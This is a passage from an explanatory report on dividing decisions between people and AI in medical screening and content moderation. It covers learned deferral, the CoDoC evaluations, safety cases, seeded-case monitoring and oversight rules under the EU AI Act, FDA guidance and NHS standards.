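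Diagnosis and moderation are both decision tasks, for which synergy averaged −0.27. For tasks in which people create something, such as writing, it averaged +0.19, though that could be chance. The yearly average rose from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, but the 2023 figure could also be chance, and the search for studies ended before most of today's language models existed.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, with an average synergy of 0.22 and a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the most relevant one, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. The combination scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that advice often fails to produce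 synergy, but it provides very little evidence about division of labour.

### Experiments that gave people no chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that the average is too pessimistic. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

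| | Average synergy without feedback | Average synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The evidence for the first difference is weak, because the data are only 2.4 times as likely under models in which feedback matters as under models in which it does not. For studies with explanations, the ratio is 21. Explanations would plausibly help more when people can find out which ones were wrong, but this comparison is based on only 24 results with both explanations and feedback.

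Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no study in the collection randomly varied feedback, so researchers may have given it mainly on tasks where people were already likely to do well. In three studies with more detailed data, participants learned over time to agree with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would bring them closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it, they would also have to recognise its mistakes.

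Even if feedback works, doctors and moderators get little of it in ordinary work.

### Why better AI makes synergy harder

A more accurate AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct, but its advice also improves their accuracy more over working alone. In an invented example, a reviewer is right 75% of the time when working alone, 95% when the AI's advice is correct, and 40% when it is wrong.

| AI alone | Reviewer with AI | Gain over reviewer alone | Gain over the better of the two |
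|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | +3.5 points | +3.5 points |
| 80% | 84.0% | +9.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 90% | 89.5% | +14.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 98% | 93.9% | +18.9 points | −4.1 points |

An organisation that compares assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones would report larger gains with every new model, but would not notice when the reviewers began making the results worse than the AI's alone. To improve on the 98% accurate AI, this reviewer could wrongly reject no more than about one in 120 of its correct recommendations.

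As AI models improve, reviewers will probably follow them more often and check them less. Organisations will therefore have less reason to ask people to confirm every decision for the sake of average accuracy. They may still have good reason to ask for human review where it catches rare but very harmful mistakes, as Vaccaro and colleagues also argue.

### A rule for choosing who decides

Learned deferral makes the division of labour part of the software's training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to an expert. Each case should go to whichever of them has the lower expected cost. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the rule is:

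defer if P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(classifier is right | *x*)

Here *x* is all the information the software has about the case. The V(*x*) rule from the fact-checking experiment has the same form, except that participants could also see the AI's probability.

Suppose a model is 90% sure about a post, and moderators are right about 93% of similar posts. The rule sends the post to a moderator. But if a review costs 5% as much as a mistake, the expected cost is 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12 with the moderator and 0.10 with the model, where a mistake costs 1, so the model should decide.

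To learn who is better at which cases, the system needs past cases with both the right answer and the expert's decision. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and train it to minimise:

loss = −log *q*(right answer) − *m* · log *q*(defer)

The model divides its confidence *q* among the possible answers and "defer". The value of *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. Training therefore always rewards the right answer, but rewards deferral only on cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, *q* for each answer becomes proportional to the chance that it is correct, and *q*(defer) to the chance that the expert is correct. Choosing the option with the highest *q* then follows the rule.

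Training both parts together also lets the classifier focus on cases experts find difficult. In a test on small photographs, simulated people modelled on real annotators were right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system scored 96.3%, while a system that estimated the classifier's and the person's accuracy separately scored 95.1%.

Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the expert or the classifier alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged as hateful or offensive than other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 percentage points for a simulated expert and 23 for the classifier, but 45 when the separately trained system divided the tweets between them. Their own method did not significantly reduce the problem. The gap could widen this way if the classifier was confidently wrong about harmless tweets in African-American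 English and so never passed them to the expert. The expert would then correct the classifier's mistakes only on other tweets.

### CoDoC: deferral around an existing medical AI

A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, therefore built CoDoC, which needs only the AI's confidence score. It works like this:

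1. Developers collect past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. They estimate how the scores are distributed among patients with the disease whom the clinician caught or missed, and among healthy patients whom she cleared or flagged. They smooth these estimates because there may be only a few dozen patients with the disease.
3. They decide how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity, then find the range of scores in which the clinician does better than the AI.
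4. When a new patient's score falls in that range, a clinician decides without the AI. Otherwise the AI's decision stands.

The AI would flag every patient who scores above its alarm threshold. Deferring to the clinician on these patients helps the healthy ones she would clear and hurts the sick ones she would miss. Below the threshold, deferring helps sick patients she would catch and hurts healthy ones she would wrongly flag. CoDoC defers wherever the weighted benefit is larger than the weighted harm.

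The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for some of the main tests. The British comparison is with double reading, and the tuberculosis row shows the AI product that gained most.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, set for sensitivity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| British mammograms, set for specificity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
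| American mammograms, second dataset | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, chest X-rays | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

The British test set had 25,856 women, 414 of them with cancer. The first setting would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading but caused about 250 more false positives. Dvijotham and colleagues count the lower specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, which is generous for a screening programme. The second setting is more clearly an improvement, because it reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per examination. The American result looks even better, but its test set contained only about 30 cancers.

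The tuberculosis test used X-rays and laboratory results from 23,954 people in Dhaka. Five commercial AI products all outperformed the radiologists. CoDoC improved three of them by referring roughly one case in three or four to a radiologist, but it did not significantly improve the two strongest. To test whether a better rule could, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. The confidence score did not identify the cases where radiologists would help, though a rule that also used the image might do better.

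These were all simulations with old cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical". The radiologists had made their decisions while reading an ordinary mix of patients, and nobody knows whether they would do as well on a worklist containing only cases on which the AI had low confidence. A similar system for liver fibrosis, in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. These results justify a trial, but they don't show how such systems would perform in a clinic.

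### Separate roles for doctors and AI

Rajpurkar and Topol want radiology to move in this direction. In a passage quoted by Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they argue that merging human and AI work into a single process can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose in their 2025 editorial:

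- **AI first:** software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets it.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the images, then software drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they work together on the rest.

A hospital could switch between these arrangements, perhaps with the AI going first for chest X-rays at night and the doctor going first when teaching. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising arrangement.

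It is also the only one of the three in which AI has no influence on the diagnosis. In the AI-first arrangement, a mistake in the summary could mislead the radiologist as easily as a wrong mark on the image. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that a good summary would help, because clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy and AI predictions did not. MASAI used triage but not full case allocation, since a radiologist still read every mammogram.

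Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patients' outcomes. That is sensible, because the case for giving doctors and AI separate roles still rests mostly on simulations and on the failures of assistance. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for doctors and AI to diagnose together, instead describes strong opportunities to design better interaction between them.

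### What division of labour could cost

A deferral rule can become outdated when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this by applying a mammography AI to an American population it had not been trained on. The AI became less accurate, but after they tuned CoDoC on local cases, the combination of AI and radiologists still beat either alone. But the tuning used 8,783 local cases with known outcomes, including 139 cancers, which a small hospital might take years to collect.

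People would also be left with the harder cases, so their workload would fall by less than their number of cases. In PRAIM, radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal about twice as fast as the untagged ones. If the median times are close to the averages, removing the tagged mammograms, 57% of the total, would save only about 41% of the reading time. The remaining hours would be more demanding, but cancers would also be less rare, perhaps 14 per 1,000 examinations instead of 6, which could help radiologists stay alert.

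Accountability is harder to settle. When software alone clears a woman who has cancer, no radiologist has made the mistake, so the hospital and the manufacturer need to agree beforehand who is responsible. In the mock-jury experiments, radiologists had read the scan, so the results cannot show how jurors would judge a case in which nobody had. Requiring a person to confirm every case makes someone accountable, but it is a poor safeguard if that person has no time to check.

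Radiologists may also lose practice if software decides the easy cases. A trainee who sees only doubtful images may never learn how much normal ones vary, and an experienced radiologist could lose her sense of it. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this happens, because their endoscopists still examined every patient. Hospitals could send radiologists a random 5% of the cases that software would normally decide, which in the PRAIM example would be about 3% of all examinations. Radiologists would get some practice with easy images, and the hospital could notice when the rule had stopped working.

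### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the main results from each case. "Relative accuracy" means how the AI alone compared with people alone.

| Case | Arrangement | Relative accuracy | Reference standard | Feedback to reviewers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Triage, with marks after a first look | Not measured in the trial | Strong: biopsies and two years of follow-up | Slow for missed cancers | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings |
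| Chest X-rays | AI probability shown during reading | AI better than 78% of radiologists | Moderate: five specialists | Examples beforehand | No change in average accuracy |
| Colonoscopy | Boxes on live video | AI cannot examine alone | Good for removed growths, none for missed ones | Pathology results for removed growths | Adenomas in 44.7% of patients instead of 36.7%; possible loss of unaided skill |
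| Language-model advice | Chatbot on request; automatic alerts in Nairobi | GPT-4 well ahead on test cases | Moderate: graders; stronger in the Nairobi patient trial | Coaching in Nairobi | 2 points higher on test cases, possibly chance; fewer errors in Nairobi but no proven health benefit |
| Hate speech review (Snapchat) | Human-made explanations shown with posts | Not measured | Weak: crowdworkers' labels | Usually none in ordinary work | 7% faster, no clear change in accuracy |
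| Fact-checking (GPT-4o) | AI decides confident cases, people the rest | AI ahead, 73% to 69% | Fairly strong: checked against Wikipedia, with some wrong labels | After every statement | 74.9%, against 72.3% when people decided everything with advice |
| Large platforms | Automated removal, review queues and appeals | Only company claims | Weak: internal rulings and appeals | Only on contested decisions | No controlled comparison |

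Only the fact-checking experiment compared advice and division of labour directly, on the same task with similar participants. Division of labour scored 2.6 points higher, even though participants had unusually good feedback. This is fairly strong evidence for that task, but professionals who are much stronger in their subject than the AI might benefit more from advice.

The breast screening result matters more for practice because it comes from a large randomised trial with real patients. It supports using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets, but it doesn't show that AI could safely clear women without human review.

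Large platforms have gone furthest in letting software decide alone, but they have some of the weakest evidence about whether its decisions are right. A platform could run the fact-checking comparison on its own moderation queue.

In colonoscopy, the software cannot take over a share of the patients, so any improvement has to come from better advice or a more thorough inspection.

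## Safety assurance for workflows with a human reviewer

The safety of an AI system with a human reviewer depends partly on how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches. Hospitals and platforms often defend these systems by pointing out that a person checks the output, but that doesn't establish how many errors the person catches. Suppose the software misses 5% of cancers, and radiologists working alone would find 80% of the ones it misses. If they did equally well when using the software, 1% of cancers would be missed by both. But if they look less carefully at images the software hasn't marked, and find only 50% of those cancers, 2.5% would be missed. The software's miss rate and the radiologists' unaided performance are the same in both cases, so only measuring the radiologists' performance with the software in use can show which figure is right.

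A drop of this size is realistic. If software missed 5% of cancers and radiologists performed like the mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment, about 3% of all cancers would go undetected by both, instead of 1.5%.

Radiologists can also dismiss cancers that the software found. If they dismiss 3% of these, they miss another 2.85% of all cancers. Added to the 2.5%, this makes 5.35%, slightly more than the software would have missed on its own. An organisation therefore needs to show how often the whole workflow fails under ordinary working conditions, and compare that rate with that of the practice the workflow replaces.

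### Defining the use and the reviewers

Assurance starts with a written statement of who will use the system, on which cases and how. A breast screening programme might specify radiologists with more than two years' experience, a maximum of 50 examinations an hour, one version of the software, and AI marks that stay hidden until the radiologist has looked at the images. The programme's safety evidence covers only that use. If it later shows the marks from the start, or lets trainees read alone, it needs new evidence.

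A platform should specify the languages, post types, policy version and the time moderators have for each post. Results from moderators who took 18 seconds over an English post are weak evidence of how well moderators will judge a Burmese post in eight seconds.

The statement should also set acceptable failure rates in advance, separately for each kind of mistake. MASAI did this by setting a limit of a 20% rise in interval cancers. Some may think 20% is too generous, but anyone can see the limit and dispute it.

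### Seven ways the workflow can fail

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm before it has harmed anyone. For a workflow with a human reviewer, it should include at least these seven hazards.

| Hazard | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts wrong advice | A radiologist clears a mammogram because it has no marks | A first look without marks |
| Reviewer rejects correct advice | A clinician closes an alert about a dangerous dose | Fewer and more accurate alerts |
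| Reviewer and AI share a blind spot | Both mistake quoted abuse for hate speech | Checks on cases where they agree |
| Overload | Moderators accept labels unread after a surge in posts | A limit on pace, even if the queue grows |
| Drift | A new scanner makes the software less accurate | Local tests after each change |
| Lost skill | An endoscopist searches less well without the software | Regular sessions without AI |
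| AI outage | A programme has too few radiologists to work without the software | Reserve staff and a rehearsed fallback |

The team then estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, chooses controls, and estimates both again. Controls can create new hazards. For example, limiting how fast moderators work leaves more violations online for longer, so the platform must decide which posts can wait.

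Hazards can also combine. In MASAI, radiologists made about 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it. If a programme cut its staff to match the lower figure, it would need about 80% more readings on the day the software failed, from radiologists who may have lost some practice at reading without AI.

### Testing reviewers on the AI's own mistakes

The next step is a reader study, in which reviewers judge cases with known answers, with and without the AI. The cases must include many that the AI gets wrong. If the software misses 10% of cancers and the test set contains 50 cancers chosen at random, only about five will test how reviewers perform when the AI misses a cancer.

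The mistakes should also come from the product the hospital plans to use, because planted errors can differ from real ones.

Finding enough cancers that the software missed takes a large archive of examinations. A study needs roughly 100 independent readings of these cancers to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that radiologists catch. In a population with six cancers per 1,000 examinations, software that misses 10% of cancers will miss 100 in about 167,000 examinations. Ten radiologists could instead each read ten missed cancers from the same small set, but those readings would not be independent, because radiologists often overlook the same cancers.

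Researchers should report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. A hospital can then weight the two results by the AI's error rate at that hospital, as in the break-even calculation for language-model advice. Half of the participants should read cases first without AI and then with it, and the other half should do the reverse, so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

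Participants in a reader study know they are being tested, and frequent AI errors may make them more careful than they would be in practice. A good result is therefore necessary but not enough to show that the workflow is safe.

### Silent running and staged rollout

In silent running, the software analyses live cases but clinicians don't see its output. This lets the hospital find technical faults, check the alarm threshold on its own machines and compare results between groups of patients, without any risk from bad advice. In the British mammography study, for example, the threshold needed resetting.

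Silent running also measures how often reviewers working alone catch the cases the AI misses, which is 80% in the opening example. That rate falls to 50% when reviewers see the AI's output, but silent running can't measure the drop because reviewers can't be misled by output they don't see.

Reviewers should therefore start using the system in stages, perhaps at one clinic or on one type of post, with conditions for each expansion set in advance. An organisation with several sites can randomise the order in which they start. Sites still waiting then provide a fair comparison, so a change in patients or workload is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the software, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study.

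Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, which errors occurred and how users' performance changed with practice. Following the guideline makes it harder to publish an accuracy figure without reporting what the doctors did, but it doesn't make a system safe.

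### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a hospital sees no serious failures in the first 300 cases. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in 1,000 fails, a team needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A single failure among the 3,000 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 in 3,000.

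It is easy to count the wrong cases when estimating a miss rate. If 3,000 women attend screening, about 18 of them will have cancer. Even if the programme could confirm that it missed none of them, it would have 18 successes at finding cancer, not 3,000, and its true miss rate could still be roughly one in six. This estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If a platform finds no wrongful removals only because nobody appealed, it has not tested whether its removals were correct.

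### Monitoring after launch

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject, is the easiest thing to monitor because the software records it automatically. But a low rate can mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. The following example compares two invented departments with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions each.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
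| Cases where the AI is wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 35 | 10 |
| Correct advice overridden | 5 | 30 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 10 | 170 |

The departments differ in quality, but a manager who saw only their override rates would think they were equally good. The rate is more useful as a warning that something has changed, as when radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study began rejecting far fewer flags.

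Organisations can use planted test cases, also called seeded cases, to measure directly how well reviewers check the AI's advice and to give reviewers feedback. Each case should appear in the ordinary queue with the AI's original output. Some should carry wrong advice and some correct advice, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score if all the advice were wrong. The organisation must remove the seeded cases before anyone acts on them, so that no patient gets a letter about someone else's scan.

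Individual scores on seeded cases are very imprecise. A moderator who catches 16 of 20 wrong labels has a measured rate of 80%, but her true rate could be from 56% to 94%. Pooling results across a team gives a usable figure. Ranking moderators by 20 cases each would mostly reflect chance.

In a blind second review, another reviewer judges a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. The sample must include cases where the AI and the first reviewer agreed, to catch mistakes they share. If a platform reviews 2,000 decisions this way and finds 60 errors, the true error rate is probably between 2.3% and 3.8%. Cancer screening is harder to check this way because 2,000 cleared mammograms might contain only a handful of missed cancers. A programme could sample more heavily from images with middling scores, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

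Outcomes are the best evidence, but they usually take the longest to collect. Interval cancers can take two years to appear, by which time the hospital may be using a different version of the software. In moderation, successful appeals arrive within days, but they cover only the removals that people chose to contest.

### When to stop, and what to fall back on

Before an organisation comes to depend on the software, it should decide what results would make it stop using it. Suppose a team normally catches 80% of seeded errors and receives 50 a month. It could agree to suspend the AI advice and investigate whenever it catches 33 or fewer. If the team's true rate is still 80%, chance will trigger this rule in about 1.4% of months. If the true rate has fallen to 50%, the rule will detect the drop within the month more than 99% of the time. With only ten seeded errors a month, no threshold would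 come close to combining so few false alarms with such reliable detection.

The fallback has to be something people can still do. A screening programme can return to double reading if it has enough radiologists, and occasional sessions without the software would let them practise the fallback and keep their skills in use. If a platform's classifier fails, moderators can't review every post, so the platform might stop automatic removals for ambiguous categories such as hate speech, rank the review queue by user reports and how widely posts are spreading, and accept that more violations will stay up for a while.

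Software updates need the same care as failures. Suppose a new version halves the software's misses from 10% of cancers to 5%, but radiologists trust it more and catch only 20% of its misses instead of 60%. The software and radiologists together would still miss 4% of cancers, the same as before the update.

### What a safety case looks like

A safety case collects all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the software itself, a common method is AMLAS, which came from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, describes six stages with reusable patterns for the argument. The stages run from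 defining the scope and safety requirements, through the data, training and testing, to deployment.

AMLAS covers the machine learning component, which does not include the human reviewer. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in its environment. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. A hospital that completed only AMLAS would have good evidence about the 5% of cancers that software misses, but none about how many of those its radiologists catch.

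English health care already divides safety assurance between manufacturers and the organisations that use their systems. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. In practice, each side keeps a hazard log and writes its own safety case report, and the hospital's report must cover its staff and working conditions.

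The table sketches a case for an English hospital that wants to adopt MASAI's workflow. Its overall claim is that, in this programme, AI-supported reading leads to no more than an agreed number of extra interval cancers compared with double reading.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software works on local images | Manufacturer's AMLAS case; silent running | Few local cancers |
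| Radiologists catch enough of the cancers it misses | Reader study on its real misses; review of interval cancers | Readers may be more alert in a study |
| Radiologists rarely dismiss correct marks | Follow-up of women with rejected marks | Results take up to two years |
| The overall workflow is acceptable | MASAI; staged rollout | One Swedish reading centre; up to 18% more interval cancers remains possible |
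| The programme can work without AI | Rehearsed double reading | Depends on keeping enough staff |

The programme should treat a gap in the evidence as a reason to limit its use of the software. For example, if it has too few local cancer cases to check the software on women with very dense breasts, two radiologists could keep reading those women's mammograms until it has more.

A safety case for hate speech review can use the same structure, though no equivalent standard requires platforms to write one. The overall claim might be that moderators who are shown the AI's label remove no more than 2% of the permitted posts they review and leave up no more than 10% of the violating ones.

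| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model works in each language and under the current policy | Tests against rulings by policy specialists | Specialists may disagree |
| Moderators notice wrong labels | Seeded posts, including quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs | Moderators may learn to recognise them |
| Labels improve decisions, not only agreement | Labels hidden on a random share of posts; blind review | Costs specialists' time |
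| Moderators have time to check | Time per post, compared with accuracy | Surges in workload |
| Users can correct what remains | Appeals decided without the original label in view | Many people never appeal |

The 2% and 10% limits are only examples. Choosing real limits means deciding how much permitted speech is worth losing to remove a given amount of abuse, which testing cannot determine.

### What European law requires

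*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, text as amended in July 2026). Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

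Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

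None of this applies to medical AI yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now says they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Medical devices are in the second group, and existing device law covers them in the meantime.

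The Omnibus may also narrow the duties before they begin, because it allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027 and publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but need not guarantee any particular level.

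Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Separate verification is important because the two-person crews studied by Skitka and colleagues did no better than people working alone.

Content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 generally doesn't cover it. The Digital Services Act covers it and already applies. Its Article 20, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, deals with complaints about platforms' decisions, such as an appeal against a removal. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse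 its decision without undue delay.

This duty covers only the handling of complaints, so software may still make the original removal alone. Article 20 also sets no minimum time for the human review and doesn't require the reviewer to judge the post without seeing the AI's label. A platform could have someone confirm the software's answer in a few seconds and argue that it had complied. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that argument, but such a brief review would be poor evidence that appeals correct mistakes.

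### American and British rules

In the United States, the main issue is whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its current guidance on the boundary. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four conditions that software must meet to fall outside device regulation:

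1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps mammography, chest X-ray and colonoscopy software under FDA oversight. A language model that reads only a doctor's notes might fall outside that oversight. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because a doctor who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. It cites automation bias here, including errors of commission and omission.

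The time limit can change how FDA treats nearly identical products. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. The National Law Review notes that FDA removed most of the older wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third condition, but now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth.

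The fourth condition is that the software is intended to let doctors review the reasons for its advice. It doesn't require proof that they do so, although FDA says some developers may need usability tests. A hospital that buys unregulated advice software therefore can't assume that someone else has tested it with doctors. Planted errors misled doctors in Pakistan even though they could review the chatbot's reasons.

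FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices and how they should manage a product over its lifetime. The draft was still marked "not for implementation" in July 2026, and the final version is on the B-list, the lower-priority agenda of FDA's device centre. Evidence about reviewers would naturally belong in the draft's appendix on usability evaluation.

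FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its AI and how it will test them. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application each time, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. This is sensible for software that improves often, but hospitals should still repeat their seeded-case tests after an update.

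FDA guidance is not legally binding. The legal status of the English standards is less clear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required, but the review of the standards says health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty. Parliament has since created powers to make compliance compulsory, including for IT suppliers, and future versions will probably be issued under those powers.

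The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 found gaps in the coverage of AI and asked for stronger monitoring after launch, and a consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. Better standards may not be enough, though, because a study reported by BMJ Group (2026) in August found NHS organisations in England "systematically failing to comply" with the existing ones. A safety case written only to satisfy a rule and never updated provides little more assurance than the claim that a human checks the output.

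### Do oversight rules protect patients or assign blame?

Critics argue that a legal duty of human oversight can make things worse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the human overseer a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits a moderator who has 36 seconds per post and a label that is usually right. It also fits a radiologist whom jurors judge more harshly because the software found what she missed.

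In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to put that evidence to public review, before it uses an algorithm.

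Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, raise similar concerns about Article 14. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working context cause automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. A provider could claim to have met this duty by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. If a radiologist then missed a cancer at the end of a long shift, the hospital could cite the same paragraph in its defence.

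Defenders of the Act can reply that it places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, including suitable interfaces, and Article 26 requires the deployer to give those people authority and support. An employer that sets impossible quotas would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. Human review also prevents harm. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists avoided false positives by not recalling every woman with a top score.

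The reply is fairly convincing about what the Act says, but it doesn't address Green's point about evidence. Article 14 doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors, or expressly require anyone to measure that rate with the AI in use. Technical standards could fill that gap, since the Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with these articles. If those standards required reader studies that include the AI's own errors, and seeded cases after launch, a hospital that gave its radiologists too little time to check the AI's output would have to explain its own results before it could blame one of them.
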